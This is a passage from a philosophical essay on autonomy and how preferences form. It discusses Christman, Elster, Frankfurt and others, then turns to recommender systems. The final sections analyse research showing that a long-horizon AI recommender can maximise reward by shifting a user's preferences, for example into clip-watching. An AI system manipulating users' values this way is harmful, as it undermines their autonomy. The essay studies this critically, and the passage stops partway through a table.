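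The revised test also handles Beth worse than the old one did. Suppose a colleague tells her what the dean did. She now has Ann's values, and by those values her earlier self was wasting her talent, so she may decide that the dean did her a favour. If she is not alienated, Christman can deny that she is autonomous only by showing that something distorts her reflection, but she reasons as well as Ann. Killmister complains that Christman never properly explains this part of his theory. Christman lists uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs, a lack of minimal education and "manipulation", but doesn't say what makes something manipulation.

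Killmister nevertheless defends Christman against the most common criticism, that a thoroughly socialised woman will approve of her own socialisation. If she has compared what she learned with the rest of her beliefs and made it part of her outlook, a critic who still says it isn't hers seems to assume that she had a self before she was socialised, and most of these critics deny that such a self exists. Beth's case is different because she did have an earlier self, and her colleagues and diary could provide evidence of it. So it makes sense to use both of Christman's questions, but for different people. If an adult had settled values before the change, a judge can ask whether she would have resisted it. For values that go back to childhood, it is better to ask whether she would disown them now if she knew where they came from.

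### The fox and the grapes

A person's wants can change without her noticing, even if nobody tampers with them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox changes his belief, which may now be false, but he could instead have kept thinking the grapes were sweet and stopped wanting them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. An adaptive preference is one a person forms by adjusting her wants to what is available.

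Elster criticized the utilitarian idea that society should satisfy whatever wants people have. If the fox doesn't want grapes, a utilitarian will see no loss in keeping them from him. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference doesn't seem to justify withholding them.

Adjusting one's wants to one's circumstances is often wise, and Elster did not condemn it in general. A runner whose knee is beyond repair may decide to learn to love swimming, and go to the pool every morning until he does. Stoics and Buddhists recommend something similar on a larger scale. Elster called this character planning. It is deliberate, whereas adaptation, as in the fox's case, happens without the person noticing. He observed that people who adapt tend to belittle what they can't have, while people who plan their characters tend to find more to like in what they can.

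Deliberateness matters for autonomy because the swimmer knows what he is doing and why, so he can reconsider if a surgeon finds a way to mend his knee. The fox's indifference lasts only as long as he doesn't understand its cause. Once he notices that he began to think the grapes were sour when he gave up jumping for them, he no longer has a reason to think so.

That makes Elster's distinction useful, but it doesn't settle every case. *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003) argues that a person's autonomy can also suffer when she deliberately resigns herself to oppression. Suppose a girl's parents will pay for her brothers to go to university but not for her, and she trains herself to stop wanting to go. She planned this as carefully as the swimmer did. If she still thinks the arrangement is unfair and would apply if she had the money, her plan looks like sensible self-protection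 by someone who governs herself but has too few options. But the easiest way to stop wanting something is to come to believe that one was never entitled to it. If she has done that, she may not be able to reconsider even when she has the money.

### The deferential wife

Thomas Hill's *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973) describes a woman who may have reached that point. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his career, counting her own friendships as nothing by comparison. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She readily agrees that women are the equals of men, if not their superiors, but believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family. She is happy, and proud of how well she serves hers. Andrea Westlund, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives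 on Autonomy*, remarks that she resembles Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", who took the leg whenever there was chicken and sat in any draught.

Hill objected that the wife lacks self-respect. Philosophers have since used her to argue about autonomy, because she seems to pass every test of endorsement, but many people doubt that she runs her own life.

Procedural theories, such as Gerald Dworkin's, accept any values if nothing has interfered with the person's reflection on them. Their defenders reply that she may well run her own life. Marilyn Friedman, a feminist who holds such a view, thinks a woman can autonomously choose a subservient life if she has reflected on what matters to her, acts on it, and would hold to it against some opposition. Friedman doesn't recommend such a life, but she thinks a woman's choice of it doesn't by itself show that someone else is in charge of her.

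Natalie Stoljar thinks this leaves out what she calls the feminist intuition, that women who act on oppressive norms are not autonomous. Her main examples were women who had taken risks with contraception, from a study by the sociologist Kristin Luker. Some believed that pregnancy and motherhood make a woman worthier, which Stoljar considers false. Philosophers call theories like hers substantive because they restrict the content of the values a person can act on autonomously.

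Killmister objects that Stoljar begs the question by in effect defining autonomy as the absence of oppressive norms, rather than saying what autonomy consists in and then showing how a false norm damages it. An account of the damage would help a judge more, because the judge would then know what to look for.

Marina Oshana located the problem in the wife's situation. On her relational view, autonomy depends partly on a person's actual standing among other people, including how much power they have over her. If the husband decides where they live and what they spend, his wife doesn't govern her life, even if she agreed to the arrangement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view implies that someone who enters a life under another person's command freely, rationally and without manipulation is still not autonomous in it. The same reasoning seems to apply to a nun who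 has taken a vow of obedience.

In Westlund's view, an autonomous person must be ready to answer for her choices when other people challenge them, but she need not hold particular values or be in a particular situation. Westlund's version of the deferential wife can only repeat her husband's reasons. Westlund contrasts her with an anti-feminist who lives the same way but can be autonomous, because she can give her own reasons for thinking it right.

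This test is attractive because it allows for conservatives, but Killmister shows that it works poorly for people at both extremes. Westlund denies autonomy to an anti-feminist who will say only that the Bible commands it, since Westlund sees this as refusing to engage. But people often can't justify their foundational beliefs any further, and Julie might have nothing to add to her conviction that women should not mutilate their bodies. People at the other extreme fluently justify choices that weren't theirs. The psychiatrist Albert Moll told a hypnotised man to wrap a flowerpot in a cloth when he woke, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, and explained that the plant had looked cold and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his idea.

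Critics object that Stoljar and Oshana recognise autonomy only in people who live in approved ways. Diana Meyers, whom Killmister quotes, wrote that such theories "promiscuously stigmatize women as victims". The charge is a little unfair to Stoljar, who judges a woman's motives rather than the life she chooses. A housewife could count as autonomous if her motives were not false and oppressive, but somebody still has to decide which motives are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one reply, which is to build into the theory only values that reasonable people with different outlooks could share. That would rule out the harshest judgements, although people who disagree about the family may also disagree about who is reasonable.

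A judge can use much of what the relational theorists noticed without accepting their definitions. A procedural theorist can recognise that other people can damage a person's ability to govern herself, for example by keeping her from developing enough self-respect or trust in her own judgement to form a view. In the wife's case, it would help to know what happened the last time she disagreed with her husband, whether she has money and friends of her own, and whether anyone ever mocked or punished her for having opinions. If she has always had other choices and her husband would be glad to hear her views, her deference is much more likely to be her own, even if the judge would not want to live that way.

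### Changes a person could not have approved in advance

All the tests so far compare a preference with the person's outlook before or after the preference developed. But people have little basis for judging some of the best changes in their lives before they happen. An eight-year-old can't endorse a love of geometry she hasn't yet developed, and the adult who loves it may struggle to imagine the life she would have had without it.

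L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) makes a similar point about adults, and her main example is having a first child. A woman can read about parenthood and look after her sister's baby, but Paul argues that she can't know what having her own child will be like until she has one. It may also change what she cares about most. So she can't decide in the usual way, by imagining each future and asking which she would prefer. She lacks the information, and it isn't clear whether her present or her future preferences should count. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally if she chooses in order to find out what her new life and preferences will be.

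Suppose the woman prized her independence and used to find talk about babies tedious. Six months after the birth, she wants little more than to be with her son. Exhaustion and hormones, rather than argument, caused much of the change, and her earlier self might have been appalled. Hardly anyone would say that she has lost her autonomy in this matter. But a judge who relied on whether she would have resisted the change had she foreseen it might have to say that she has. He would do better to consider that she decided to have the child knowing that it would change her, and that she can still think about her life as a mother, complain about it and rearrange parts of it.

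Other changes are slower and need the person's effort throughout. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. At first the symphonies bore her. She can't yet give the reason a music lover would give for listening, but she isn't listening merely to pass the course. Callard calls the student's reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value she so far grasps only dimly but hopes eventually to understand. If she succeeds, she will have helped to create the outlook from which she endorses the music.

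Callard's account explains why a preference can be a person's own even if she couldn't have endorsed it on its proper grounds beforehand. The account can also fit a cult recruit, who may begin with a dim sense that the group has something valuable and work hard to see it. His teachers will tell him that his doubts show how much he still has to learn, and a music teacher might say the same to a student. But the student can skip a concert, listen to jazz, ask friends with other tastes what they think, and conclude after a year that Brahms is not for her. A cult that separates its recruit from his friends and punishes him severely for doubting takes away his means of finding out that he was wrong.

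In her essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change by the process that produces it. A change is illegitimate when the process undercuts the person's own part in determining what she comes to value. An AI system could therefore go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones, for instance by narrowing a person's values so that they have less room to develop.

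Her second warning is a useful correction to history tests. A judge who treats every change in a person's preferences as damage would want systems to keep people as they are, and a feed that did so might have stopped the music student from getting past her first tastes. But the distinction is a matter of degree. Most people who persuade, teach or entertain make some conclusions easier to reach than others, so the judge still has to decide how much interference with a person's own part in forming a preference is too much.

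### Reconstructing a history

Suppose Hannah wants to quit her job and restore old houses after a year in which the feed showed her one renovation video after another. The judge should start with what she wanted before, and records from the time are better evidence than memories. Hannah may have written to a friend two years ago that she longed to work with her hands. The judge also needs to know what the feed showed her and when, and what else happened that year. If her employer passed her over for promotion in March and the new wish appeared in April, the videos may have had little to do with it.

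He should then look at how the influence worked. Hannah may have known that the company chose videos to keep her watching, and she may have seen plenty of videos about rotten beams and bankrupt owners. But if the feed stopped showing her these failures because she tended to close the app after them, she had much less chance to assess what she was learning to want. Her explanation of the change is evidence, but it could be sincere and still wrong, as it was for Moll's subject.

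The judge should tell Hannah what he has found and ask what she thinks, as Christman's revised test suggests. His wording could sway her answer, since she may disown the wish if he says that an algorithm planted it in her, and keep it if he says that the feed helped her discover a passion. He could try both the most hostile and the most flattering descriptions that are still true. If she stands by the wish under both, it is probably hers.

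The most common mistake is to treat every influence that a person did not choose as manipulation. Hannah didn't choose her first renovation video, but she wouldn't have chosen to live next to someone renovating a house either, and that could have influenced her without manipulating her. Anyone who alleges manipulation should be able to say which of the person's abilities the influence bypassed or weakened, and how. The speed of the change is poor evidence, because people sometimes change their lives after one conversation and are right to, and a cult may take years to recruit someone.

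A bad history also doesn't entitle anyone to reverse the change. Suppose the university finds out what the dean did and can give Beth her old values back, but she refuses because she loves her work. If the university operates on her anyway, it will do to the present Beth what the dean did to the earlier one. It can instead dismiss the dean, tell Beth the whole story, give her a year's leave to find out whether she misses her old life, and promise to keep the offer open.

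## When the tests disagree: reason or attachment

A person can respond to every good reason and still not recognise her choice as her own. She can also love something so wholeheartedly that no reason would make her give it up. In both cases the tests of reason and attachment disagree, and anyone judging an influence on her has to know which matters more. Frankfurt thought that love mattered more, that people govern themselves by acting on what they love, and that reason gets its practical authority from love.

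### Frankfurt's argument against the pure will

People sometimes have to do things even though nobody forces them. A pianist with a competition coming up has to practise, and a debtor has to pay because he promised. In *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love* (1994; online 2009), Frankfurt added love to ambition and duty as a source of such necessity. A son who sits up all night with his dying father may not be pursuing a goal or thinking of a duty, but he would say he couldn't be anywhere else.

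Frankfurt used such cases against Kant. His argument has five steps:

1. A person acts autonomously when her own will governs what she does.
2. For Kant, the autonomous will is a pure will, which contains no inclinations and nothing else that is particular to one person. It is therefore the same in everyone.
3. Since nothing in the pure will is particular to her, she does not obey herself by obeying it.
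4. What she cannot help loving limits what she can will, and so defines her will as hers.
5. So when she acts from love, her own will governs her, and she acts autonomously.

The third step is the weakest. "Her own" can mean what belongs to a person or what distinguishes her from others. Her heartbeat is her own in the first sense, although everybody has one. Kant called the rational will a person's proper self, and would have said that each of us has one.

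Frankfurt's later Tanner Lectures make this step even harder to defend. In them he lists things that almost nobody can help caring about, such as staying alive, being healthy and having some contact with other people, and he treats these concerns as part of each person's own will. But if my love of life is my own even though nearly everyone shares it, the moral law can't be alien to me just because everyone shares that too.

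The lectures also offer a better reason for thinking that the pure will is impersonal. Frankfurt says that reason compels assent and doesn't reveal character. Someone who follows a proof shows us little about herself, and we don't react to fools as we do to sinners. This is true of proofs but not of most practical reasoning. Two nurses may have the same reasons to leave a badly run hospital, but how each weighs her patients, her pay and her sleep reveals a good deal about her.

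Frankfurt defended the fourth step partly by arguing that a will with no fixed limits would be too empty to be anyone's, so its decisions would be arbitrary. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* rejects this argument, holding that people can care about things autonomously without such limits. Ordinary life seems to support that view. A woman who has translated Russian novels for thirty years may be able to imagine giving up the work, yet it may still define her better than her love of staying alive does.

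### Agamemnon's two loves

Frankfurt used the myth of Agamemnon to show what happens when people act against what they love. Agamemnon commands the army sailing to Troy, but winds hold his ships at Aulis until he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. In Frankfurt's account, quoted in *Love and Identification with the Beloved* (Whiting, 2025), Agamemnon loves both his daughter and his army, and both loves define him, so he has to betray himself whichever he gives up. Once he has done so, the man he was in a sense no longer exists, and his story can't go on. Frankfurt thought people have a primitive need to keep their wills united, and that love has authority over us largely because of this need.

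In Aeschylus's play, however, Agamemnon comes home ten years later, having won the war, and his wife kills him, partly in revenge for Iphigenia. Her revenge would make little sense if the man who killed Iphigenia had ceased to exist at Aulis. Chappell (2023), in *Agamemnon at Aulis*, also finds a gap between the text and what Bernard Williams wanted it to illustrate.

If Agamemnon's love had made it impossible for him to will his daughter's death, he couldn't have ordered it. If it hadn't, it is hard to see how love sets the limits of the will. *Betrayal of Love and Volitional Necessity* argues that Frankfurt can't explain betrayal on either of two readings of love's necessity. In the lectures, Frankfurt avoids part of the problem by stipulating that lovers never waver, though he admits in a footnote that someone with irreconcilable loves may have to cut off part of himself or live in turmoil.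 So his theory gives its clearest answers about undivided people, whom a judge is least likely to need help with.

### Where reason gets its authority

Even if Frankfurt's argument against Kant fails, he might be right that practical reason depends on love. His main argument for this is a regress. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, but to know whether the difference is important, we need another judgement of importance, and so on. Frankfurt concludes that the regress can end only in what a person actually cares about. She can't work out what she *should* care about from a neutral position, because until she cares about something she has nothing to reason from.

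David Hume held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no error of logic, but he calls the person volitionally irrational because his will lacks limits that other people's wills have. Frankfurt thinks something would be wrong with the man even if the man weighed the two outcomes calmly and decided to spare the world.

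A person's loves can also need correcting. A man may find that his love of success is ruining his peace of mind, and learn which of the two he loves more. He may have misunderstood what he loves, or been wrong about whether he loves it. Frankfurt thinks that once the man has learned all he can about himself and the things he cares about, there is nothing further to get right. If other people's loves then require them to destroy what he loves, there may be no rational way to settle the conflict.

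The regress argument begs the question against anyone who thinks some differences matter in themselves. Such a person would stop the regress at, for example, the fact that a child is in agony, and deny that its importance depends on anyone caring about it. Frankfurt replies that a judgement of importance has to rest on something other than importance, but his opponent does not accept this. Still, he is right that people can't work out how to live by reasoning from nothing, and that a judge learns little by asking Hannah what a person with no attachments would do about her feed.

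Korsgaard (2006), in *Morality and the Logic of Caring*, replied that caring commits a person to reasons that others can share. Suppose a father wakes the doctor next door at three in the morning because his son has a high fever. He thinks the fever gives the doctor a reason to get up, even though she does not love the boy. If his love were the only reason, he would have to tell her that he was the one who needed help.

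This fits many kinds of caring, but perhaps not all. A collector who loves owning the only surviving copy of a stamp may be glad if nobody else sees any reason to want it. Frankfurt could also say that the father is appealing to something the doctor already cares about, such as sick children. To rule this out, Korsgaard needs her further claim that reasons can't be private, which Frankfurt need not accept. Even if she is right, she has shown only that a father who ignores other people's children is inconsistent, so his love for his son could still be his own.

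In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon (2002) objects that Frankfurt writes as though a desire were a mere force until the person approves of it. Scanlon thinks that most desires already involve seeing something as a reason. He imagines a teacher whose hated rival has a daughter at the school. The teacher can't stand the thought of how pleased the rival would be to see her in the lead role of the school play. That pleasure keeps striking him as a reason to deny her the part, although he judges that it isn't a good one. When he reflects, he is assessing whether the rival's pleasure counts against giving her the part, not deciding which of his desires to rank higher.

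That describes the teacher's conflict better than a contest between forces would. It also explains how a person can be unable to decide otherwise and still make the decision herself. Someone who considers jumping from a moving car can hardly avoid concluding that broken bones are a reason not to, but the conclusion is hers because it depends on her judgement. Some of Frankfurt's volitional necessities may work the same way. The mother who couldn't bring herself to sign the adoption papers may have seen a decisive reason not to sign, even though she had earlier decided that the baby would be better off elsewhere.

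But Scanlon doesn't show that reasons are independent of what people care about. Frankfurt can say that the teacher assesses his spite by comparing it with his concern for his pupils. Scanlon also concedes that love for a person often needs no justification and that offering one can be inappropriate. He claims that love, once it exists, consists partly in treating the other person's good as a reason.

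Scanlon is more persuasive about whom a lover has in mind. Frankfurt traced love's authority to the lover's identity, so that anyone who betrays the person she loves also betrays herself. Scanlon finds this "a little too self-referential", because the thought of betraying someone we love is devastating mainly for that person's sake. Whiting makes a related point using Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, in which Sethe, who has escaped from slavery, kills her small daughter so that slave-hunters can't take the child back. Sethe acts for her children with hardly a thought for herself. Whiting concludes that lovers need not identify with those they love.

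### Whether some things are unworthy of love

Susan Wolf, who invented JoJo, replied to Frankfurt that some things are not worth loving. Suppose a man spends forty years memorising old telephone directories. He knows exactly what they are and loves them wholeheartedly, so Frankfurt has nothing to correct. At seventy he says he has wasted his life. The natural interpretation is that he thinks the directories never deserved so much devotion, since he has learned nothing new about them and doesn't mean merely that he has lost interest. Frankfurt struggles to account for that thought.

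People who agree with Wolf need not say that we should love things in proportion to their merits, or that a mother should prefer the cleverer boy next door to her son. Wong (2025) compares love with anger. An insult can make anger appropriate, but it isn't irrational to stay calm if one has other grounds for doing so. Similarly, there can be proper grounds for love that don't oblige anyone to love, and people can love without them.

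However, the collector of telephone numbers may have governed his life perfectly well, since people can waste their lives autonomously. Using Wolf's point as a test of autonomy would assume that nobody can truly own a worthless attachment, which Frankfurt denies. The judge can instead treat it as a reason to ask how a man came to love something that hardly anyone would ordinarily love.

David Velleman went further than Wolf and denied that love and the moral law are opposed in spirit. In *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), he starts from Kant's distinction between things with a price, which an equivalent can replace, and persons, who have dignity and cannot be replaced in this way. A person has this dignity because of her rational nature, by which Velleman means her capacity to care about things reflectively rather than her intelligence. Respect and love are both responses to this value: respect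 restrains us from using her, and love disarms our emotional defences, so that she can move us and hurt us.

On this account, a lover singles someone out without thinking that she is worth more than other people. A man may love his wife's walk because it expresses the person she is, and he may fail to love equally valuable people because he can't see into them as well or has no attention left for them. Velleman also denies that love must include a desire to help the other person or be with her, since many people dearly love a relative whose company they can't stand.

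If Velleman is right, acting from love can be a way of responding to a reason, so the two standards conflict less often than Frankfurt supposed. The account works best for adults who know each other well. Parents love a newborn baby before it can care about anything reflectively. Velleman allows that people can also love things without a rational nature, but then he has to identify some other value that they are responding to, and it isn't obvious what that would be for a family farm or a football club.

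He also separates love from attachment. In his view, a husband who stopped really looking at his wife years ago may still be so attached to her that he would leap to save her without thinking. The distinction is useful, but using it to classify every unreasonable love as mere attachment begs the question. Frankfurt chooses his examples too. As McKeever (2019) notes in *What Can We Learn about Romantic Love from Harry Frankfurt's Account*, Frankfurt regards romantic relationships as poor models of love because of their distracting elements. A judge can't choose her examples, and most of the love that comes before her will be mixed with habit, need and vanity.

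### The rescuer's extra thought

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of a conflict between love and impartial principle. A man can save only one of several people in danger, and he saves his wife. Williams remarked that she might have hoped his only motive would be that she was his wife. If he also needed the thought that morality permits a man to save his wife in such situations, he would have "one thought too many".

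Kantians answer that the man doesn't need to think about principles while he is in the water. It is enough that he would notice and stop if he were doing something wrong. Velleman believes this concedes too much, since it assumes that involving conscience too closely would spoil love. He agrees that the man should save his wife, but mainly because of the couple's commitments and shared history. He argues that love alone would also make the man more sensitive to the other people in the water.

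That may be how love ought to work, but a man who dives straight for his wife hasn't shown that he loves her any less. And if their shared history is his reason for saving her, she may have a similar complaint, because she could hope that he would save her without reviewing their commitments either.

Frankfurt at first seems better placed, because he thinks that for some people certain choices are out of the question and even deliberating about them is a bad sign. But if the man's love has authority because betraying his wife would mean betraying himself, then his full motive is that she is his wife and that letting her drown would divide his will, so it contains an extra thought too. Frankfurt can fairly reply that this explains love's authority and need not enter the man's mind, but a Kantian can also say that the moral law explains a motive's authority without entering the man's mind.

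The rescue therefore favours neither standard of autonomy. Reasons-responsiveness does not require a person to state her reasons, so a judge who demands a conscious justification for every loving act is misapplying the test. If the man sees that his wife has already reached the bank and turns to help a stranger, he is responding to reasons even if he is thinking only about swimming.

### A farm and a brother

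Tomas, a fictional farmer, is fifty-eight and runs the dairy farm his grandfather started. His daughter shows him that it has lost money for eleven years and that his back won't last until he has repaid the loan. He spends the winter checking her figures, asks the bank and a neighbour, finds she is right, and sells the farm. A year later he would still give the same reasons for selling. But he says the sale felt like something another man did, and he takes the long road into town to avoid passing the farm gate.

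Tomas is autonomous about the sale by the test of reasons. He recognised the reasons for selling and acted on them, and he would have kept the farm if the figures had been different. Scanlon would presumably agree. Tomas still feels he has reasons to be at the farm at milking time, and those feelings are his, but he has judged that they weren't enough to justify keeping it. Korsgaard would look at his practical identities. He can't endorse the sale as a farmer, but perhaps he can as a father who doesn't want to leave his debts to his children.

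Frankfurt's verdict depends on what Tomas loves most. The accounts may have shown him that he cared more about sparing his family than about keeping the farm, in which case he sold it out of love. But if he loved the farm above everything and gave in only because he couldn't answer his daughter, Frankfurt would have to say that he betrayed himself. Wolf and Velleman have less to say about his autonomy. Wolf could grant that the farm deserved his love without concluding that he should have kept it. If Velleman is right that love has no built-in aim, Tomas can sell the farm and still love it.

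The harsher version of Frankfurt's verdict is hard to accept as a judgement on the daughter's influence. If a sound argument undermined a man's autonomy whenever it went against what he loved, she would have respected Tomas's autonomy better by hiding the accounts. But recording only that Tomas responded well to reasons would also be a mistake. If he never makes another plan or cares about another piece of work, he has lost part of what he governed his life with, even though nobody took it from him unfairly.

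Ruth, who is also fictional, is devoted to her younger brother. For nine years she has lent him money and he has gambled it away. She has seen his bank statements and a letter in which he boasts that she is easy to fool. None of this has changed her devotion or her belief that he will repay the next loan, and she has never wished to love him less.

Ruth seriously fails the test of reasons, but only where her brother is concerned, because no evidence about him affects what she expects of him. She runs a shop competently, and she would refuse him the money she has put aside for her daughter's operation. In Kant's terms, her devotion would be a passion only if it stopped her comparing it with her other wants, and her willingness to refuse him that money suggests that it doesn't.

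Ruth's love for her brother easily passes Frankfurt's test, because she can't help loving him and doesn't want to be able to. Her loans are harder to defend on his view, because Frankfurt also thinks that lovers should understand what they love, and paying for her brother's gambling hardly serves his good. Scanlon could accept that her love needs no grounds but insist that her belief about repayment does. Wolf could say that the brother is worth loving but not trusting. If Korsgaard is right, Ruth can't treat his troubles as a reason for other people to help him while ignoring the troubles of anyone he has cheated.

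Velleman holds that love involves seeing a person as he really is, so he might doubt that Ruth loves her brother. That seems too strict, since Ruth may know her brother better than anyone does and still fail to see how he is with money.

Her love and her belief should be judged separately, because evidence is supposed to change beliefs, but people often admire a love that survives bad news. Suppose Ruth said that he would never repay her and that she would rather lose the money than see him on the street. Her devotion would be as unresponsive to evidence as before, but she would know what she was doing, and both tests would count the loan as autonomous.

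### Three ways to decide

A judge could require people to pass both tests. Pugh's theory comes close, since it requires a person's desires to fit with preferences she holds rationally. An influencer then couldn't escape criticism by leaving his victim contented, or by giving her good arguments for a life she finds alien. But hardly anyone is both reasonable and wholehearted about everything, so many ordinary choices would fail. The combined test also wouldn't show what went wrong. Tomas and Ruth would both count as lacking autonomy, although he may need time to grieve and she needs somebody to keep her brother away from the bank.

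Other philosophers treat autonomy as having several dimensions and don't insist on a single verdict, since a person can do well on one dimension and badly on another. Catriona Mackenzie distinguishes three. Self-determination concerns the freedom and opportunities a person has to shape her life, self-governance is her capacity to make choices that express her values, and self-authorisation is regarding herself as entitled to make those choices and to answer for them. Killmister proposes four, which cover how a person takes on commitments and how she honours them, both as someone with a particular identity and as an agent who has to act.

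These lists don't match the division between reason and attachment exactly. Mackenzie, for instance, puts both competence and authenticity under self-governance. But a judge can borrow the method and report the two results separately. Tomas then does well on reasons and badly on endorsement, while Ruth has the opposite result about her loans. This is more informative than calling both of them non-autonomous, and it allows for degrees. It is less helpful when a court has to decide whether to freeze Ruth's account, because the court must choose one or the other despite her mixed result, and neither theory provides an agreed way to weigh the dimensions against each other.

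The remaining option is to choose the standard by its purpose. Suppose Ruth's sister asks a court to take control of Ruth's money. The court should set a low threshold for competence, because a mistake would take away a competent adult's right to run her own affairs, and because most people are unreasonable about somebody they love. Ruth understands what a loan is and manages the rest of her life, so the court should refuse without making her prove that her brother deserves her help.

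Suppose instead that an investigator wants to know whether the brother undermined Ruth's autonomy. The investigator can use a more sensitive standard, since he is not proposing to overrule her. He can compare Ruth with how she was nine years ago and look for a decline in either her response to reasons or her endorsement of what she does. A decline is not enough by itself, because honest argument can also leave a person estranged from a choice, as Tomas's case shows, so the investigator has to find out how the change happened. If the brother forged receipts and turned Ruth against the cousin who kept her accounts, he weakened her ability to judge him, and the fact that she still adores him does not excuse this.

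This seems the best of the three options, provided the judge keeps the two results separate. But a judge who may choose the standard can choose the one that gives the answer she wants, just as observers tend to find a person's true self in whatever they approve of. She should therefore state the purpose and the standard before she looks at the case, and record the results of both tests even if only one will decide it.

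A finding made for one purpose can also be used for another. The investigator may conclude that the brother damaged Ruth's judgement about his loans, and her sister may then take the report to court as proof that Ruth can't manage her money. The investigator should state plainly in the report that the finding doesn't prove this.

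## Measuring how far a system has changed what people want

An investigator who compares Ruth with the woman she was nine years ago has to rely on letters, receipts and memories. The company behind a feed has a dated record of everything its users opened, skipped or watched to the end. This record shows how their behaviour has changed, but a change in behaviour can have causes other than a change in what they want.

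### What clicks leave out

Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference. A shopper who takes the pears when the apples cost the same has revealed that she preferred pears that day. Franklin and colleagues point out that recommenders rely on the same inference. Their makers have largely given up asking users to rate things, because ratings were worse at predicting what people would do. Many systems also use collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who have behaved alike want the same things. This is sensible if the aim is to predict the next click. But according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the standard measures of a recommender's accuracy, such as the click-through rate, also treat behaviour as the truth about whether users are satisfied.

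Suppose Viktor uses a news app. In January, half the stories he opens are local news, 30 per cent are sport and 20 per cent are about financial markets. By June, local news has fallen to 20 per cent and markets have risen to 50. The company's record of what he opens doesn't show why. He may have come to find markets fascinating. He may have learned that his pension fund is in trouble, which changed his beliefs but not his wants. The app may have added a finance section for beginners, giving him something he would always have liked. Or he may tap the flashing price alerts whenever he is bored, and wish he didn't.

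*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Many people complain about heated online arguments yet still click on posts that outrage them. They may underestimate how much this harms them over time, see no alternative, or give in to an impulse. Someone judging a system would rather know people's considered preferences, but nobody can read them directly from a log of clicks, because the clicks weren't made under those better conditions.

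Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem either. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that cognitive biases often stop users from stating their preferences accurately, and that using a recommender helps form the preferences it is supposed to discover. Questions can also shape preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read about survival rates rather than death rates, although the odds were identical. Viktor may give one answer if the app asks whether he wants fewer stories about money, and another if it asks whether he wants to keep an eye on his savings.

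### Which preferences a recommender satisfies

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that the usual justification for recommenders is defective. According to that justification, a recommender estimates what users prefer and then recommends things that are good for them. This holds only if choices reveal preferences and satisfying those preferences makes people better off. They contend that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and so no theory of which preferences matter for welfare. In their view, researchers appeal vaguely to old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

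Viktor's case shows how the justification can fail. If he taps price alerts out of boredom, his choices don't reveal what he prefers. If he prefers market news only because he wrongly believes his pension is in danger, the app can satisfy his preference and leave him worse off.

A recommender's predictions can also be self-fulfilling. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) urge researchers to investigate this problem. If the app predicts that Viktor will want market news and fills his screen with it, he will probably open more of it. The company could then report that its system had become better at predicting what he wants.

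A company could escape Khosrowi and Beck's criticism by claiming only to predict clicks and not to benefit anyone, but that would not answer a complaint about autonomy. If the company says it respects users' autonomy by giving them what they want, it has to say which wants it means and why it may count those its own system produced.

### Two selves and eight objectives

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this question a mathematical form. Engineers often use a Markov decision process to model a system that acts repeatedly. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system should follow the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.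 If the reward function represents what a person wants, the model assumes that her wants never change.

Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They use a family of reward functions, $R_\theta$, one for each "cognitive state" $\theta$ the person might be in. This state includes her preferences and anything else that affects how she evaluates things, such as beliefs and emotions. As in Kanwal and Tran's later model, the system's actions help determine both the person's next state and the world's.

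Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who wants a system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want to see them all the time. They call this situation normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

A made-up case with simpler numbers shows how much depends on which self a system serves. Lena values an evening of reading at 6 and an evening of short clips at 2. After one evening of clips, she would permanently value clips at 9 and reading at 1. Without the feed, she would read every evening and her values would not change. The feed can suggest something to read or show her clips, and she does whatever it suggests. The table gives the total value of ten evenings.

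| Who rates the evenings | Ten evenings of reading | Ten evenings of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Lena as she is now | 60 | 20 |
| Lena as the clips would make her | 10 | 90 |
| Lena as she is on each evening | 60 | 83 |

The 83 consists of one evening that her present self rates at 2 and nine that her altered self rates at 9. If the system adds up her ratings as she gives them, the best policy depends on how far ahead it plans. Reading scores higher over one evening (6 to 2) and over two (12 to 11), but clips score higher over three (20 to 18). Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple models with two selves and an irreversible change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the changed self can get more reward on average than the original one. Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait earns a click immediately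 and loses the user's trust later, and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't count the later loss.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose. Here is what each would recommend for Lena over ten evenings.

| Objective | What it counts | Result for Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each evening as she rates it at the time | Clips |
| Final reward | All evenings as she rates them at the end | Clips |
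| Initial reward | All evenings as she would have rated them at the start | Reading |
| Natural shifts reward | All evenings as rated by the selves she would have been without the feed | Reading |
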